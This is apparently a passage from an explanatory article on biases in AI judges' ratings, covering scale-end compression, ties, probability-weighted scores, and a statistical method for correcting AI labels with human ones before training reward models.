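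Some of this is a scale-end effect that any imperfect judge would show. An image model trained on human scores is a useful comparison because it was subject to the same noisy labels. GPT-5's slope was only 0.049 lower than the image model's, and 34.0% of GPT-5's scores erred towards the middle, compared with 25.6% for the image model. The difference is statistically significant but much smaller than it appears from the counts for GPT-5 alone.

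Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-5 could give top scores but tended not to when a drawing deserved one. It gave a 5 to 26 drawings with a human score of 4 and to 22 with a human score of 5. But from these counts, it also seems that GPT-5 could barely tell the two groups apart, which is a different problem from avoiding the top score. Showing it 30 scored examples raised its accuracy from 22% to 52% on drawings with a human score of 5, but only from 35% to 41% on those with a human score of 0.

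Other judges' scores cluster near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate pairs of AI answers to 5,000 prompts, one answer at a time and without a reference answer. On a 1 to 10 scale, the preferred answers often averaged above 8, but some judges also gave the rejected ones an average of 7 to 8. On a 1 to 5 scale, Llama 3.3 70B gave both answers the same score in 42.5% of pairs.

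These judges were also inconsistent at a temperature of 0.7. Across ten calls, even the most stable ones gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time. One remedy is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If it assigns 70% to a 5 and 30% to a 4, the weighted score is 4.7. This breaks ties without repeated calls, and it matched or improved the judges' accuracy on pairs in most cases. But the weighted score still can't exceed 5, and it still reflects how harsh or lenient the judge is.

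A single tendency could explain both kinds of result. Suppose a judge's score rises by only half a point for each point of latent quality, and its instructions and the material determine where its scores lie:

| Formula for the score | Scores for answers worth 1 to 5 | How the judge appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + half the quality | 1 to 3 | Severe |
| 1.5 + half the quality | 2 to 4 | Avoids both ends |
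| 2.5 + half the quality | 3 to 5 | Crowds the top |

A demanding description of the top level would lower scores, as "native-like facility" may have done for the learners' essays. Without a reference answer, a judge may miss the mistakes in a fluent answer and rate it as excellent. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most answers seem strong in isolation.

But the items being rated may be enough to explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues deliberately included as many terrible drawings as excellent ones, while most answers from modern language models are at least decent. GPT-5-mini gave the top score to 78.9% of its own answers on the 0 to 5 scale, and many of those answers were probably correct. Researchers could separate these explanations by having one judge score the same answers with and without a reference, and with strict and lenient descriptions of the top score.

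### Before mixing AI and human ratings

Simply adding some human labels to a large set of AI labels doesn't correct the AI judge's bias. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 60% of pairs and an AI judge prefers it in 75%. If a team combines 10,000 AI labels with 500 human ones, the longer answer wins in 74.3% of the combined labels.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, propose having the AI judge label the human-rated pairs as well. The difference between the two sets of labels on those pairs estimates the judge's bias, and training subtracts it:

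corrected loss = loss on AI-labelled pairs − (loss with AI labels on human-rated pairs − loss with human labels on the same pairs)

In the example, the judge prefers the longer answer 15 percentage points more often than people do on the shared pairs, and subtracting this from 75% gives 60%. If the human-rated answers came from a different model, the method also reweights them to resemble the AI-labelled ones. The method corrects the AI labels towards the human ones, so any effect of the scale's ends on the human ratings remains.

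Before mixing human and AI ratings, a team should check which prompts each source covers. If people rate the hard prompts and an AI judge that compresses the gaps between scores rates the easy ones, the reward model will learn smaller gaps on easy prompts, even if the human ratings have no such trend. People and the judge should both rate some of the same answers at every level of difficulty. At least some of those answers need two independent human ratings, so that the team can sort the answers by one rating and compare the judge's scores with the other.

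The team should then compare the average scores, the slopes and the share of ties separately for easy and hard prompts. Subtracting a constant is enough if only the averages differ, but if the slopes differ, the team may do better to use the AI judge only for direct comparisons.

When a team turns ratings into pairs, both ratings in a pair should come from the same source. If the judge rates one point lower than people do, an answer that people would rate 4 will get a 3 from the judge and lose to an answer that people rated 3.5. The team should also record which version of the judge produced each label, and rescore the shared answers whenever the model, the instructions or the scale changes.
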